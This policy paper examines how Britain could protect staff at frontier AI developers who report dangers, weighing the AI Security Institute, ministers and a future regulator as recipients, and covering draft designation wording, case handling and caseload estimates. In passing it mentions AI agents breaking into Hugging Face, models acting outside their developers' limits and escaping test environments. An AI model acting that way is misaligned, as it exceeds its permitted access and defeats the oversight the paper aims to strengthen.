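For Reports A and D, a minister would mostly pass the report to the regulators that already have powers. The order would not let the minister demand the unpublished scores or the test logs.

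But the minister may also want the developer's investment, which acting on Report B could put at risk. Even if an official handled the report properly, the minister might not make a decision. Naming a minister with no role in promoting AI would help. The Home Secretary, who is responsible for MI5, would suit Report C, though some engineers would hesitate to write to the department that oversees the police.

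### Whether an order can name the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no legal existence separate from the department, and its officials act for the minister.

Ministers can probably list the institute even though it is a unit inside a ministry. Section 43F allows an order to specify "persons or descriptions of persons", and under the general rules for interpreting British statutes a person can be an unincorporated group. It is less certain that a unit inside a ministry counts as a person. Ministers can avoid the question by naming the Secretary of State in the order and giving the institute's address in the published list, as they did with the Insolvency Service. They would need to check which Secretary of State to name, because there is now a Department for Business,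 Innovation, Science and Trade.

The tester could then send her results to the institute with the same protection as if the order had named it. But in law she would be reporting to the minister, and if the minister's investment team asked for her report, the institute would have no legal ground to refuse. Being part of a department is therefore more of a problem for the institute's independence than for the tester's protection.

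### The case for and against the institute

No other candidate in Britain could assess these reports as well. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to a large amount of government computing power. It tests models' ability to help with cyberattacks, the subject of Reports A and B. The technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that the institute had tested over 30 models by June 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of what it found (Hansard, 2026).

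If the institute had itself tested the model in Report A, it could compare the company's published score with its own. For Report B, it could repeat the researcher's tests if the company gave it the model. The institute shares its findings with the Home Office and the National Cyber Security Centre, so it already has contacts who could deal with Report C. Its interim director used to be chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, which suggests that the institute knows how to handle secrets.

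The institute can also get a warning to the top of government quickly. On 30 November Burnham read MPs parts of a letter the institute had sent him over the weekend. LBC reported that the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them.

The institute's main disadvantage is that developers choose whether to cooperate. In 2024 MPs were worried that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted the government to name any company that had refused and publish the company's reasons. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the companies, as it did in 2026 when the American government temporarily blocked foreign testing.

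Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the institute's record. Anthropic had given the institute its powerful Mythos model to test, and he told the Lords this showed that AI companies have a commercial reason to put safety first. The example may show this about Anthropic and Mythos, but it is weak evidence about companies that have decided to hide a result, like those in Reports A and B.

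With a staff report, the institute would know which model and which test to ask the company about. But asking could reveal that a staff member had reported something, and if the institute asked too often, the company might stop sharing models.

The institute's closeness to both the government and the developers may also worry staff. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This experience qualifies them well to judge Report B, but an engineer at either company might still wonder whether the person reading his report was a friend of his manager.

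Ministers can also change or close the institute at any time. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that a future government with different views could do so "overnight". He proposed a private member's bill that would have made the institute an independent statutory body to test advanced models and advise the government and Parliament. The bill was not drawn in the ballot that decides which of these bills get time for debate.

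### Who wants the institute to become a regulator

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to solve the problem of voluntary access by giving the institute legal power. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would make it an independent regulator under the technology department, with three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need a training licence for any model that used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and would have to submit plans for reducing risk and shutting the model down.
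- Large data centres and cloud companies would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and know who their customers were.
- A company building products on a licensed model would need an application licence, which it would get automatically if the product added no significant new abilities.

A board could order a model to be shut down. The regulator could also enforce bans on certain behaviour, including models escaping from their test environments.

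This would give the researcher in Report B a recipient that could stop the training, at least if the training took place in Britain. The model in Report D would have broken a specific ban. But ControlAI would also forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Developers already use AI to build their next models, as the institute told Burnham in its letter, so the new regulator would begin by trying to stop something the industry does every day. Parliament could adopt the licences without the ban on AI developing AI.

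By contrast, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, universities and civil society, recommends making the AI Security Institute independent of ministers but not a regulator, because developers cooperate with a body they regard as technical and neutral. Its model is the National Data Guardian, who has statutory independence from the health department and issues guidance on the use of health data but leaves enforcement to the data protection regulator.

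Part of that argument is out of date. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute wrote that existing models posed limited risks to national security and did not justify restrictive rules, but two years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The point about trust is still persuasive, and aviation offers some support for it. The American aviation regulator asked NASA to run its reporting system because pilots would not trust an enforcer.

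The comparison with NASA is inexact because NASA receives reports from pilots about their own mistakes, whereas the institute would receive reports from staff about companies whose goodwill it needs. Developers could resent that even if the institute never fined anyone. The institute should lose little goodwill if it gets only a few reports a year and sends the enforcement work elsewhere, but this is a guess because nobody has tried this arrangement.

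The Tony Blair Institute also warns about temporary arrangements, citing the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier advisory body. The government planned to make the centre independent but never did, which made it less effective.

### The two parliamentary reports

Two committees called for a new regulator in autumn 2026, and their plans would suit staff reports to different degrees.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported in September. Its press notice, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, calls for a single independent body that would be the "central point of contact for raising concerns about the use of AI". The body could write codes of practice, require transparency and punish companies that broke the rules. Some high-risk systems would need approval in advance.

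The notice does not mention whistleblowers, though its phrase about raising concerns sounds like an offer to them. It also refers to the use of AI, so it may not cover Report B, where nobody outside the company is using the model. Parliament could easily give the body a broader role, since the committee wants legal duties at every stage of an AI system's life. A bigger practical problem is that the body would also hear from people whom an AI system had rejected for a job. Reports from developers' staff would need a separate channel, run by people who could recognise an urgent one.

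*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of MPs, lists ten gaps in British law, the tenth being "Insufficient protection for whistleblowers". Former employees had told the MPs about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the money that staff could lose by speaking up. The committee wants the government to introduce mandatory incident reporting and "protected channels for whistleblowers", in the words of SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Neither the committee's summary nor SCL's account specifies who should receive reports made through those channels.

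The committee's proposed regulator would be a good candidate. According to SCL, it would be separate from the AI Security Institute and could do the following:

- require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, which would help with Report A
- pause high-risk training and testing, which would help with Report B
- delay or ban a model's release
- suspend a service whose risks the company could not control

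If a new law required companies to report incidents and near misses, the company in Report D would have broken it by keeping quiet. Report C would describe a violation only if the law also set security standards for model weights.

Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This is a sensible answer to the dispute over the institute. The institute could keep testing, and the regulator could give orders to any company that refused to cooperate.

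### Support, opposition and the government's position

In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, had already proposed a regulator that would oversee only the most advanced AI development. They favour a flexible regulator that applies broad principles. That would suit Report B better than a long rulebook, because the regulator could judge whether the company's precautions were good enough without first finding a rule against the particular danger.

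Open Rights Group, which campaigns on privacy, wants a watchdog that is independent of government and industry, accountable to Parliament and able to block AI systems, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). That accountability would make it harder for a minister to suppress Report B.

The opponents made their case in the Lords debate in June, before either committee had reported. Lord Markham, a Conservative, thought one regulator could not cover every field in which people use AI. Lord Harper, also a Conservative, preferred a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles. Both praised the AI Security Institute. Young warned that heavy rules would favour big companies that can afford compliance departments.

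These arguments are stronger against a regulator for all AI than against one for frontier developers. A body that supervised a handful of companies would not need to understand hospitals or schools, and it could leave start-ups alone. Existing regulators applying common principles would still have no authority over the model in Report B, which has not reached any of their sectors.

Lloyd, speaking for the government in the same debate, said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use because AI has many uses and existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. Other peers reminded her that the government had promised in 2024 to place binding rules on the developers of the most powerful models.

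The government does not appear to have replied formally to either committee by early December. By convention it replies to a select committee within two months, so its reply to the November report would be due by about 18 January. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he wants an international agreement under which developers disclose risks and report incidents, and independent experts check their work. Those proposals cover reports from companies but do not mention reports from staff.

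No new regulator will be ready soon. The November report recommends a bill in the next parliamentary session, which will probably begin in 2027. Parliament would need months to pass it, and the regulator would then have to hire staff. Harper complained that politicians were still talking about the Online Safety Act after seven years. A private member's bill on superintelligence is before Parliament, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, but such bills seldom become law without the government's support.

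A British regulator would also have limited reach because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges. The regulator could stop a company from selling a model in Britain, which might be a useful threat in Report A, but it could not easily stop a training run in Texas.

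Creating a regulator would not automatically put it on the list either. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked about prescribing the Fair Work Agency, a new body that enforces employment rights. The minister, Kate Dearden, replied that the government would set up the agency in phases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Fair Work Agency* (2026). Ministers should list an AI regulator on the day it opens, because it will know least about the companies in its first months.

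### A general whistleblowing office

Some campaigners want a single public body for whistleblowers in every industry, usually called an Office of the Whistleblower. Slaughter and May's *Whistleblowing Reform* (2026) lists a 2020 private member's bill to create one, a second attempt in 2021 and another bill in December 2024. The 2024 bill would have set up an independent body to protect whistleblowers and manage their cases across the UK. None of the three became law.

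In its current, narrower consultation, the government asks whether workers need help finding the right prescribed person, since there are now over 90. It suggests either a government body that would receive reports and forward them, or an AI tool that would direct workers to the right person. The government prefers the AI tool, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The tool would be cheap, and it could help someone who works in a hospital or a bank. It would help the researcher in Report B much less, because it can't direct her to an entry that doesn't exist. She might also hesitate to describe a secret model to a chatbot, particularly one that ran on one of her employer's models.

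A forwarding body would be more useful. It could be independent of the ministers who promote AI and share the worker's name only with people who needed it. Its staff would know whistleblowing law well, so they could warn a worker before she lost her protection. It could send Report A to the competition authority and Report D to the data protection regulator. It could also send Report C to the National Crime Agency if ministers widened that agency's entry.

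For Report B, it would face the same problem as the researcher, because no listed body has clear authority over a model in training. It would also receive very few AI reports. Public administration, health and financial services account for 96 percent of the disclosures that prescribed persons receive, according to Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*. An official who mostly handles cases from those sectors might not realise that a short technical note about a power grid was urgent.

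Participants in the government's 2025 review disagreed about the remedy. *Appendices A to K understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework* lists suggestions for both a central body and more specialist recipients for particular sectors. For AI, the specialist recipient matters more, but the two could work together, with the central body protecting the worker and the specialist reading the report.

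### An interim recipient with a duty to refer

Ministers could name a temporary recipient now and replace it if Parliament creates a regulator. In Britain the recipient would almost certainly be the AI Security Institute, listed under a minister's name. Unlike simply naming the institute, this option would also have the government promise to send each report to a body that could act on it and set a date for reviewing the arrangement.

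Section 43F lets ministers specify recipients and the matters they can hear about, but it doesn't let them impose a duty to refer reports. Until Parliament passed an Act, that duty would rest on a published instruction from the minister and on agreements with the other bodies. A worker probably couldn't enforce it in court. The EU's AI Office has a similar weakness, because many of its promises to whistleblowers rest on published policy. The institute's place inside a department is an advantage here, because a minister can tell it to refer reports.

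The institute would handle the four reports roughly as follows:

1. It would compare the scores in Report A with any tests of its own, and send the case to the competition authority or the Business Secretary.
2. It would ask to test the model in Report B, and tell the responsible minister and the new Cabinet committee the same day, without waiting for the company's answer.
3. It would call MI5 about Report C immediately and leave the technical assessment until later.
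4. It would send Report D to the data protection regulator and the police, and make sure that somebody told the victim.

The National Cyber Security Centre could assess a report about a break-in during one of the institute's own tests.

The institute still couldn't demand evidence. Parliament could fix that with a short law, without creating a regulator first. The Tony Blair Institute mentions the option of giving ministers interim powers over frontier AI until a later bill creates a permanent regulator. The power to demand test records would be the most valuable for Reports A, B and D.

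The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may be too narrow to provide a recipient for staff reports. The changes that the government announced in October concern incident reports by organisations, so they would not create one. MPs or peers could propose a power to demand records from AI developers, but an amendment has to fall within a bill's scope. Lloyd described this bill as a way to protect services that the public relies on, and a bill about the operators of essential services may not cover AI developers.

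The greatest risk is that ministers will regard the problem as solved. A listed institute's annual figures and occasional successes would make a regulator seem less urgent, yet Report B would still end with a minister asking a company to stop. The order could include an expiry date, but then workers would lose their recipient if Parliament was slow. Requiring ministers to report to Parliament on the arrangement by a fixed date would be safer.

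### How to choose

A government can work through the choice in this order:

1. **Look for a body that already has authority.** If one exists and the list omits the subject, extend its entry. Don't do this for a danger that the body could not investigate.
2. **Look for people who could understand Report B.** If the country has a technical institute, name it as an interim recipient, through its minister if it has no separate legal existence. If there is no institute, name a minister or an existing general whistleblowing office, and arrange for outside experts before the first report arrives.
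3. **Check who controls the institute.** If its minister also has the job of attracting AI companies, name a different minister in the order and have the institute assess reports for that minister. If a trusted general office exists, it could receive the reports instead.
4. **Find out how soon a regulator could open.** If a bill is already before Parliament, write staff reports into the regulator's duties and use the interim recipient until it opens. If no bill is in sight, ask Parliament for a power to demand evidence and give it to whoever receives the reports.
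5. **Decide separately whether to build a general office.** It may be worth having for hospitals and banks, but AI staff should not have to wait for it.

A country with no frontier developers could reasonably name a minister and do nothing more, because the reports it receives would most likely concern a foreign company and require a foreign authority's help. Britain should do more, because frontier developers have staff in London and it has a capable institute. Ministers could use a single order to widen the National Crime Agency's entry and list the institute through a Secretary of State, without waiting for the consultation to end.

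The pathogen tester could then send her results to the institute on the first of her ten days. The institute could confirm that the model was dangerous and tell the prime minister before the release. Until Parliament acted, the company could still refuse to delay.

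## Writing the designation and running the channel

An order that lists the AI Security Institute, through a minister, would protect the pathogen tester only if it described the right subjects. Each entry on the British list names the recipient in one column and its "matters" in another. A few words there can decide whether the law treats the institute as a prescribed person or as an outsider.

### How two recent designations set their limits

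Ofcom was on the list long before it had any role in online safety. After Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, a minister added one line to the matters on which Ofcom can receive reports: "the regulation of regulated services under the Online Safety Act 2023". The minister signed *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2023* (2023) on 21 November and presented it to Parliament a week later. It took effect on 27 December.

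Suppose an engineer at a search company wanted to tell Ofcom that her managers were hiding risks to children. On 26 December she would probably have had to meet the conditions for wider disclosure. A day later she would have needed only to reasonably believe that her report was substantially true and concerned Ofcom's new work.

The new line depends on the term "regulated services", which another statute defines to include search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. A chatbot might fall within one of those groups, but the model in Report B, which is still in training and has no users, does not.

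The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which joined the list on 2 June 2026, can accept protected disclosures only about legal wrongdoing by the people and firms it regulates (SRA, 2026). These disclosures can concern almost anything the Employment Rights Act covers, and the SRA's whistleblowing policy lists danger to health and safety alongside crimes and breaches of legal obligations. Trainees, clerks and agency workers can all make them.

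A limit like this suits a body that keeps a register of solicitors, but it would protect nobody at frontier AI developers, because no British body regulates those companies.

The order that added the solicitors' regulator also took effect quickly. According to UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026), a minister signed it on 28 April and presented it to Parliament on 1 May. Workers could rely on it from 2 June, although Parliament could still object until 1 July.

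*Guidance for Prescribed Persons*, by the whistleblowing charity Protect, encourages every unlisted regulator to apply to the business department to join the list. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and might not think to apply, so ministers would probably have to start the process themselves.

### Wording tied to a breach and wording tied to a danger

*The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* contains several models that a drafter could copy.

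| The entry covers | Existing example | Would a similar AI entry cover Report B? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a law | Civil Aviation Authority: compliance with aviation legislation | No, because no law governs the training |
| Danger | Food Standards Agency: matters that "may affect the health" of the public through food | Yes, if a long blackout may affect people's health |
| The recipient's functions | Treasury: its functions under sanctions law | Only if the recipient has a relevant function |

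With wording tied to compliance, the worker can look up the law, the recipient can usually enforce it, and complaints about lawful but annoying behaviour go elsewhere. It would be a good choice for part of a future AI regulator's entry. But it would not help the researcher in Report B until Parliament passes a law on frontier models.

A designation worded around a body's functions can expand without a new order. The General Medical Council's entry covers any activity "in relation to which the Council has functions", so it expands if Parliament gives the council new ones. But Parliament has given the AI Security Institute no functions of its own, so a company's lawyers could argue that similar wording for the institute covered very little.

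Danger is therefore the best basis for an interim entry, but small differences in wording matter. The Food Standards Agency's entry covers matters that "may affect" health. Its Scottish counterpart's entry covers matters "which affect" health, and an employer could argue that this covers only effects that have already happened. The Environment Agency's entry avoids this argument by covering any "actual or potential effect" on the environment.

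The nuclear regulator's entry covers dangers to the public, but only from work on nuclear and certain defence sites. An AI entry should not be limited to particular sites, because a researcher in London may be testing a model on computers in Texas.

### An illustrative entry for frontier AI

The entry below is an illustration. The government has not proposed it, and a parliamentary drafter would want to tighten it.

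> The Secretary of State for [the department that ministers choose] is the recipient for matters relating to any of the following, whether or not anyone has broken a law or released the model, and wherever the model is: (a) actual or potential danger to the public from the development, testing, use or supply of a frontier AI model; (b) the security of a frontier AI model against theft, copying or interference; (c) the accuracy of a developer's statements about (a) or (b); and (d) any act of a frontier AI model outside the limits its developer set. "Frontier AI model" means a general-purpose AI model that is, or that its developer intends to be, among the most capable in existence.

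Report B has to pass three tests under this entry:

1. **The Act's list of failures.** The researcher must reasonably believe that her information tends to show a likely danger to someone's health or safety. A long blackout would endanger people, so she has a good argument. But the company could reply that a model in training isn't likely to hurt anyone.
2. **The recipient's matters.** Paragraph (a) covers "potential danger" from "development". The closing words deal with the company's other likely objections, which are that it broke no law, has not released the model and trains it abroad.
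3. **Truth.** She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. She ran the tests, so this should be the easiest part.

She would fail the second test under a line like Ofcom's. The illustrative entry solves that problem but can't change the first test, which the Act sets.

The same limit applies to the other reports. The evaluator with Report A would rely on paragraph (c), but she would also have to show something on the Act's list, such as deliberate concealment of a danger. The engineers with Reports C and D could probably point to a suspected computer crime.

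The definition of a frontier model is vague on purpose. A computing threshold would be more precise, but many staff don't know how much computation their employer used. Under section 43F, a worker who reasonably but wrongly thinks that a model is among the most capable keeps her protection. Leaving out the word "frontier" would protect more people but would also bring many more reports about ordinary office chatbots.

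### Handling a report

The order wouldn't tell the institute what to do when a report arrives. The government's guidance for recipients, *Whistleblowing*, sets no deadline for replying to a worker. Under it, recipients should show in their annual reports that they gave every disclosure reasonable consideration, case by case, under defined policies. The EU's AI Office allows itself seven working days just to confirm receipt, which would be too slow for Report C.

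The times below are suggestions for a small specialist channel.

| Step | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | One hour, day or night | Duty officer |
| Decide whether it is urgent | Four hours | Duty officer and an on-call technical assessor |
| Agree how to protect the worker | Before anyone contacts the company | Case officer, with the worker |
| Assess the technical claim | Three days if urgent, otherwise 30 | Two assessors with no recent ties to the developer |
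| Ask the company for evidence | One day after the assessors request it | Head of the channel |
| Refer the report | Immediately if urgent | Duty officer if urgent, otherwise the head |
| Update the worker | After a week, then monthly | Case officer |
| Close the case | When a body has acted or everyone has declined | Head, after another official reviews the file |

The first message should contain as little dangerous detail as possible. The SRA tells people who are unsure about sensitive material to speak to it or to a lawyer before sending anything. The pathogen tester could first send the type of danger, the planned release date and a safe way to reach her, and the institute could then arrange a secure transfer of the rest.

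A good form also saves time. When the Security Industry Authority joined the list, it redesigned its online form to collect information more useful in investigations. A form for AI staff should record what the worker saw personally, how many colleagues have seen the same thing, whom she has already told and whether a deadline is approaching.

A report is urgent if harm may be under way, evidence may disappear or the company is about to do something irreversible. Reports C and D are urgent on arrival. Report B should go to an assessor at once because training continues every day and the model may become more dangerous. A busy officer might put the report aside because it has no release date. Report A can usually wait a few days.

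**Protecting the worker's identity** takes more than removing a name. Prescribed persons told Grant Thornton that they often treat whistleblowers much like intelligence sources, including by managing the risk of exposure during an investigation. In a team of six, an exact score, a model's internal nickname or the wording of one test question could identify the worker. An employer can also give each person a slightly different copy of a document to trace a leak. The case officer should rewrite the report in general terms before it leaves the case officer's team, and nobody should show the company a document that the worker supplied.

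The SRA may assume that it can disclose information unless the source asks for confidentiality. A body that receives AI safety reports should instead assume that it cannot disclose information unless the source agrees. It should also tell the worker the limits of confidentiality, because a court could order it to reveal a document, and some action may be impossible without her evidence. If protecting her confidentiality would leave other people in serious danger, the head of the channel should decide whether to disclose, record the reasons and warn her before any disclosure.

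Grant Thornton found that some recipients begin by asking the organisation for assurance about the concern. With Report A, this would let the company repeat its lowest score and say that it takes safety seriously. The institute should instead ask for the records of every test. It can't force the company to answer, so the head should set a short deadline and tell the minister if the company misses it.

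When the recipient refers a case to another body, it shouldn't close the case until that body confirms that it has accepted the referral. The closing letter should tell the worker which of four results applies: the recipient found no danger, the company fixed the problem, another body has taken over, or nobody had the power to act.

Officials may dislike writing the last of these, but if the worker later goes to a newspaper, a dated letter confirming that no public body could act would help her show a tribunal that doing so was reasonable.

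### Legal gateways for sharing a report

A legal gateway is a rule that allows one body to give information to another. If the institute shares a worker's report, this doesn't weaken her protection, because she made her own disclosure to the listed recipient. But the institute must still respect confidentiality and data protection law.

| Who needs the report | What allows the institute to share it | What it should hold back |
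|---|---|---|
| MI5, or GCHQ, which includes the National Cyber Security Centre | Section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 | The worker's name, unless investigators need to speak to him |
| The National Crime Agency | Section 7 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 | The same |
| The ICO | Section 131 of the Data Protection Act 2018 | Instructions for repeating the attack |
| Other British regulators, councils and police forces | The minister's ordinary powers | Anything outside the body's subject |
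| A foreign authority | The minister's ordinary powers, preferably with a written agreement | The worker's name and any detail that could reveal it |
| The victim of a break-in | The minister's ordinary powers | Everything except what it needs to find and repair the damage |

Section 19 of the 2008 Act lets anyone give the intelligence services information that they need for their work, whether or not it concerns terrorism, and doing so doesn't breach a duty of confidence. So the engineer in Report C could call MI5 himself without breaking his confidentiality agreement. But his protection against dismissal would still depend on the stricter rules for wider disclosure, so he would be safer if the institute made the call.

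Sections 7 and 19 don't override data protection law. The institute should send only the personal information that the other body needs, and record why it sent it.

Sharing can be harder in the other direction. For example, the Enterprise Act 2002 makes it an offence for the competition regulator to pass on much of the information it holds about a business unless a listed exception applies. If Report A went to that regulator first, the regulator's lawyers might need time to decide whether the institute could see it. Ministers should settle these questions in written agreements before the channel opens.

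No general British statute covers sharing staff safety reports with foreign authorities. A minister can usually share them, but has to consider confidentiality, the rules on sending personal data abroad and the risk to the worker. An agreement between two technical institutes can set out who contacts whom, but it can't override either country's law. California's list of bodies with which the Attorney General may share reports includes no foreign government, so the British government can't assume it will receive a report made there.

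If Report B concerned an American developer, the institute could send its own technical findings to the US Commerce Department without mentioning that an employee had come forward. It should ask the department not to share the findings without permission. The company might still guess that an employee was involved, so the institute should tell the employee about the plan before sending the findings abroad.

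The duty officer should be able to approve an urgent call to MI5, GCHQ or the National Crime Agency without anyone else's sign-off. Sending a report abroad is riskier for the worker and harder to reverse, so the head of the channel should make that decision, with a lawyer's advice.

### Estimating the caseload

Nobody knows how many reports a British channel would receive. One could make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of relevant staff by the reporting rate in a comparable industry. Nuclear power is probably the closest.

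In 2024, the nuclear regulator received three allegations for the median American reactor site and 20 for the troubled Saint Lucie plant. If about 700 people work at each site, those figures come to 4.3 and 28.6 reports per 1,000 workers a year.

The other inputs are assumptions:

- Between 1,000 and 5,000 people in Britain develop, test or secure frontier models, including contractors and outside evaluators. Developers don't routinely publish this number.
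- Half of all messages fall outside the recipient's remit in the low and middle cases, and 90 percent do in the high case. The higher figure is the worst that any prescribed person gave Grant Thornton.
- Each report within the remit takes five working days, and one in four needs another 40 days of technical work. Each message outside it takes a quarter of a day.
- A full-time official works 220 days a year.

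| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant staff | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Reports per 1,000 staff | 4.3 | 4.3 | 28.6 |
| Reports within the remit | 4 | 11 | 143 |
| Messages outside the remit | 4 | 11 | 1,287 |
| Working days needed | 61 | 168 | 2,467 |
| Full-time officials | 0.3 | 0.8 | 11 |

The assumption that one report in four needs a full assessment has some support. Studies that Grant Thornton reviewed suggested that organisations investigate about a quarter of the concerns they receive, though one employer put its own figure at 10 to 15 percent.

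The high case is unlikely because it assumes that every developer generates reports at Saint Lucie's rate in a bad year, and it adds the worst known rate of misdirected messages. It is still well below what surveys of the general workforce might allow. According to the same studies, about a quarter of workers know of some wrongdoing and more than half of those don't report it. That leaves at most 125 reporters per 1,000 workers, most of whom would go to their employer.

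The nuclear rate could also be too high, because nuclear workers have had a well-known regulator for decades and AI staff would be using a new channel. But reports may arrive in bursts, especially after a public incident like the Hugging Face attack, so an annual average is a poor guide to the busiest week.

Even four reports a year would require somebody to be on call every night. Five trained people could share that work, which would take the equivalent of about two full-time posts, and borrow technical assessors from the rest of the institute. They could have any other duties except persuading developers to share their models. The institute should plan for the middle case and arrange in advance how it would add staff if the number of reports rose.

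### How a designation fails

A channel can exist on paper for years without helping anyone. Each kind of failure leaves signs that the head of the channel can look for.

| Failure | How it would show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies send reports back and forth | Workers have already tried two other bodies, or referrals come back | Make one official responsible until another body accepts the case |
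| Nobody uses the channel | A year passes with no reports | Ask staff, through a charity or union, whether they know and trust it |
| Technical detail exposes the worker | The company questions a small team or suddenly restricts a file | Stop contacting the company about the case until the worker has had advice |
| Nobody has the power to act | Developers refuse requests, and cases close without a remedy | Give Parliament the number of cases and the missing power |
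| Minor complaints take over | Officers read urgent reports late | Improve the form and add staff, but keep the entry broad |

A year without reports could mean that developers are behaving well, that staff are afraid to report, or that nobody has heard of the channel. If reports arrived independently at the estimated average of four a year, the chance of a year with none would be about 2 percent (e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018). That average is a guess, so a year without reports wouldn't prove that the channel had failed, but it would be a good reason to investigate.

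Some reports may also go unrecognised. MPs sometimes don't realise they have received a protected disclosure, according to one of the publications that Grant Thornton reviewed. The institute's testers talk to developers' staff in their normal work, and an engineer might mention a serious concern at the end of a call about something else. The testers need to know when to stop the conversation and bring in a case officer.

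The recipient may not hear about retaliation either. A worker who brings a tribunal claim can ask the tribunal to notify the relevant prescribed person, but one source in Grant Thornton's review said the tribunal rarely does. One recipient said the forms it gets often concern matters outside its remit. The case officer should therefore ask each worker directly, three months and a year after the report, whether anything has changed at work.

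If the recipient gets many minor complaints, it should sort messages more quickly, and the entry should not be narrowed. Narrowing it would reduce the number of complaints by removing protection from people with borderline concerns, some of whom would turn out to be right.

### What the annual reports reveal and miss

Most British prescribed persons must publish a report each year under *The Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2017). It covers the twelve months to 31 March and must appear within six months of that date. It has to include:

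- the number of workers' disclosures that the recipient reasonably believes qualify and fall within its matters
- the number on which it decided to take further action
- a summary of what it did, and of how the disclosures affected its work
- an explanation of its functions and objectives

Reports that a worker makes on the employer's behalf don't count, so a developer's own incident filings would not inflate the figures. Anonymous reports count unless the recipient has reason to believe the sender was not a worker.

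These figures can show whether anybody uses a channel and whether the recipient usually acts on the reports it receives. Protect quotes the government's hope that the figures will make whistleblowers more confident that recipients take them seriously. When Grant Thornton asked prescribed persons about this, some thought the annual reports built trust, but one called the duty "a completely pointless exercise". Another thought they encouraged freedom of information requests from people trying to identify whistleblowers. The risk of identification would be greater in an industry with only a few employers.

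"Further action" is a broad category in the government's *Whistleblowing* guidance. A referral counts, and the recipient only has to have decided on the action by the end of the year. If the institute referred Report B to a regulator that ignored it, the case would still count.

The recipient doesn't have to publish how long it took, whether the danger ended or whether the employer punished the worker. It can also leave out reports that it reasonably believes fall outside its matters, so a worker whom four bodies turned away might not appear in any of their figures. A report that arrived on 1 April 2027 might not appear in the published figures until the end of September 2028.

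A more serious problem with listing the institute under a minister's name is that the law would not require an annual report, because the *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* exempt ministers. Ministers could promise to publish one anyway, or amend the regulations to remove the exemption for this entry. Both Houses had to approve the original regulations, so an amendment would probably need their approval too.

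A useful annual report would also say how many messages fell outside the remit, how long it usually took for an official to read a safety report, and how many referrals other bodies accepted. If the totals are too small to publish safely each year, the institute could give the exact figures to a parliamentary committee in private. The committee should also be told how many cases closed because nobody had the power to act, and which power was missing in each.
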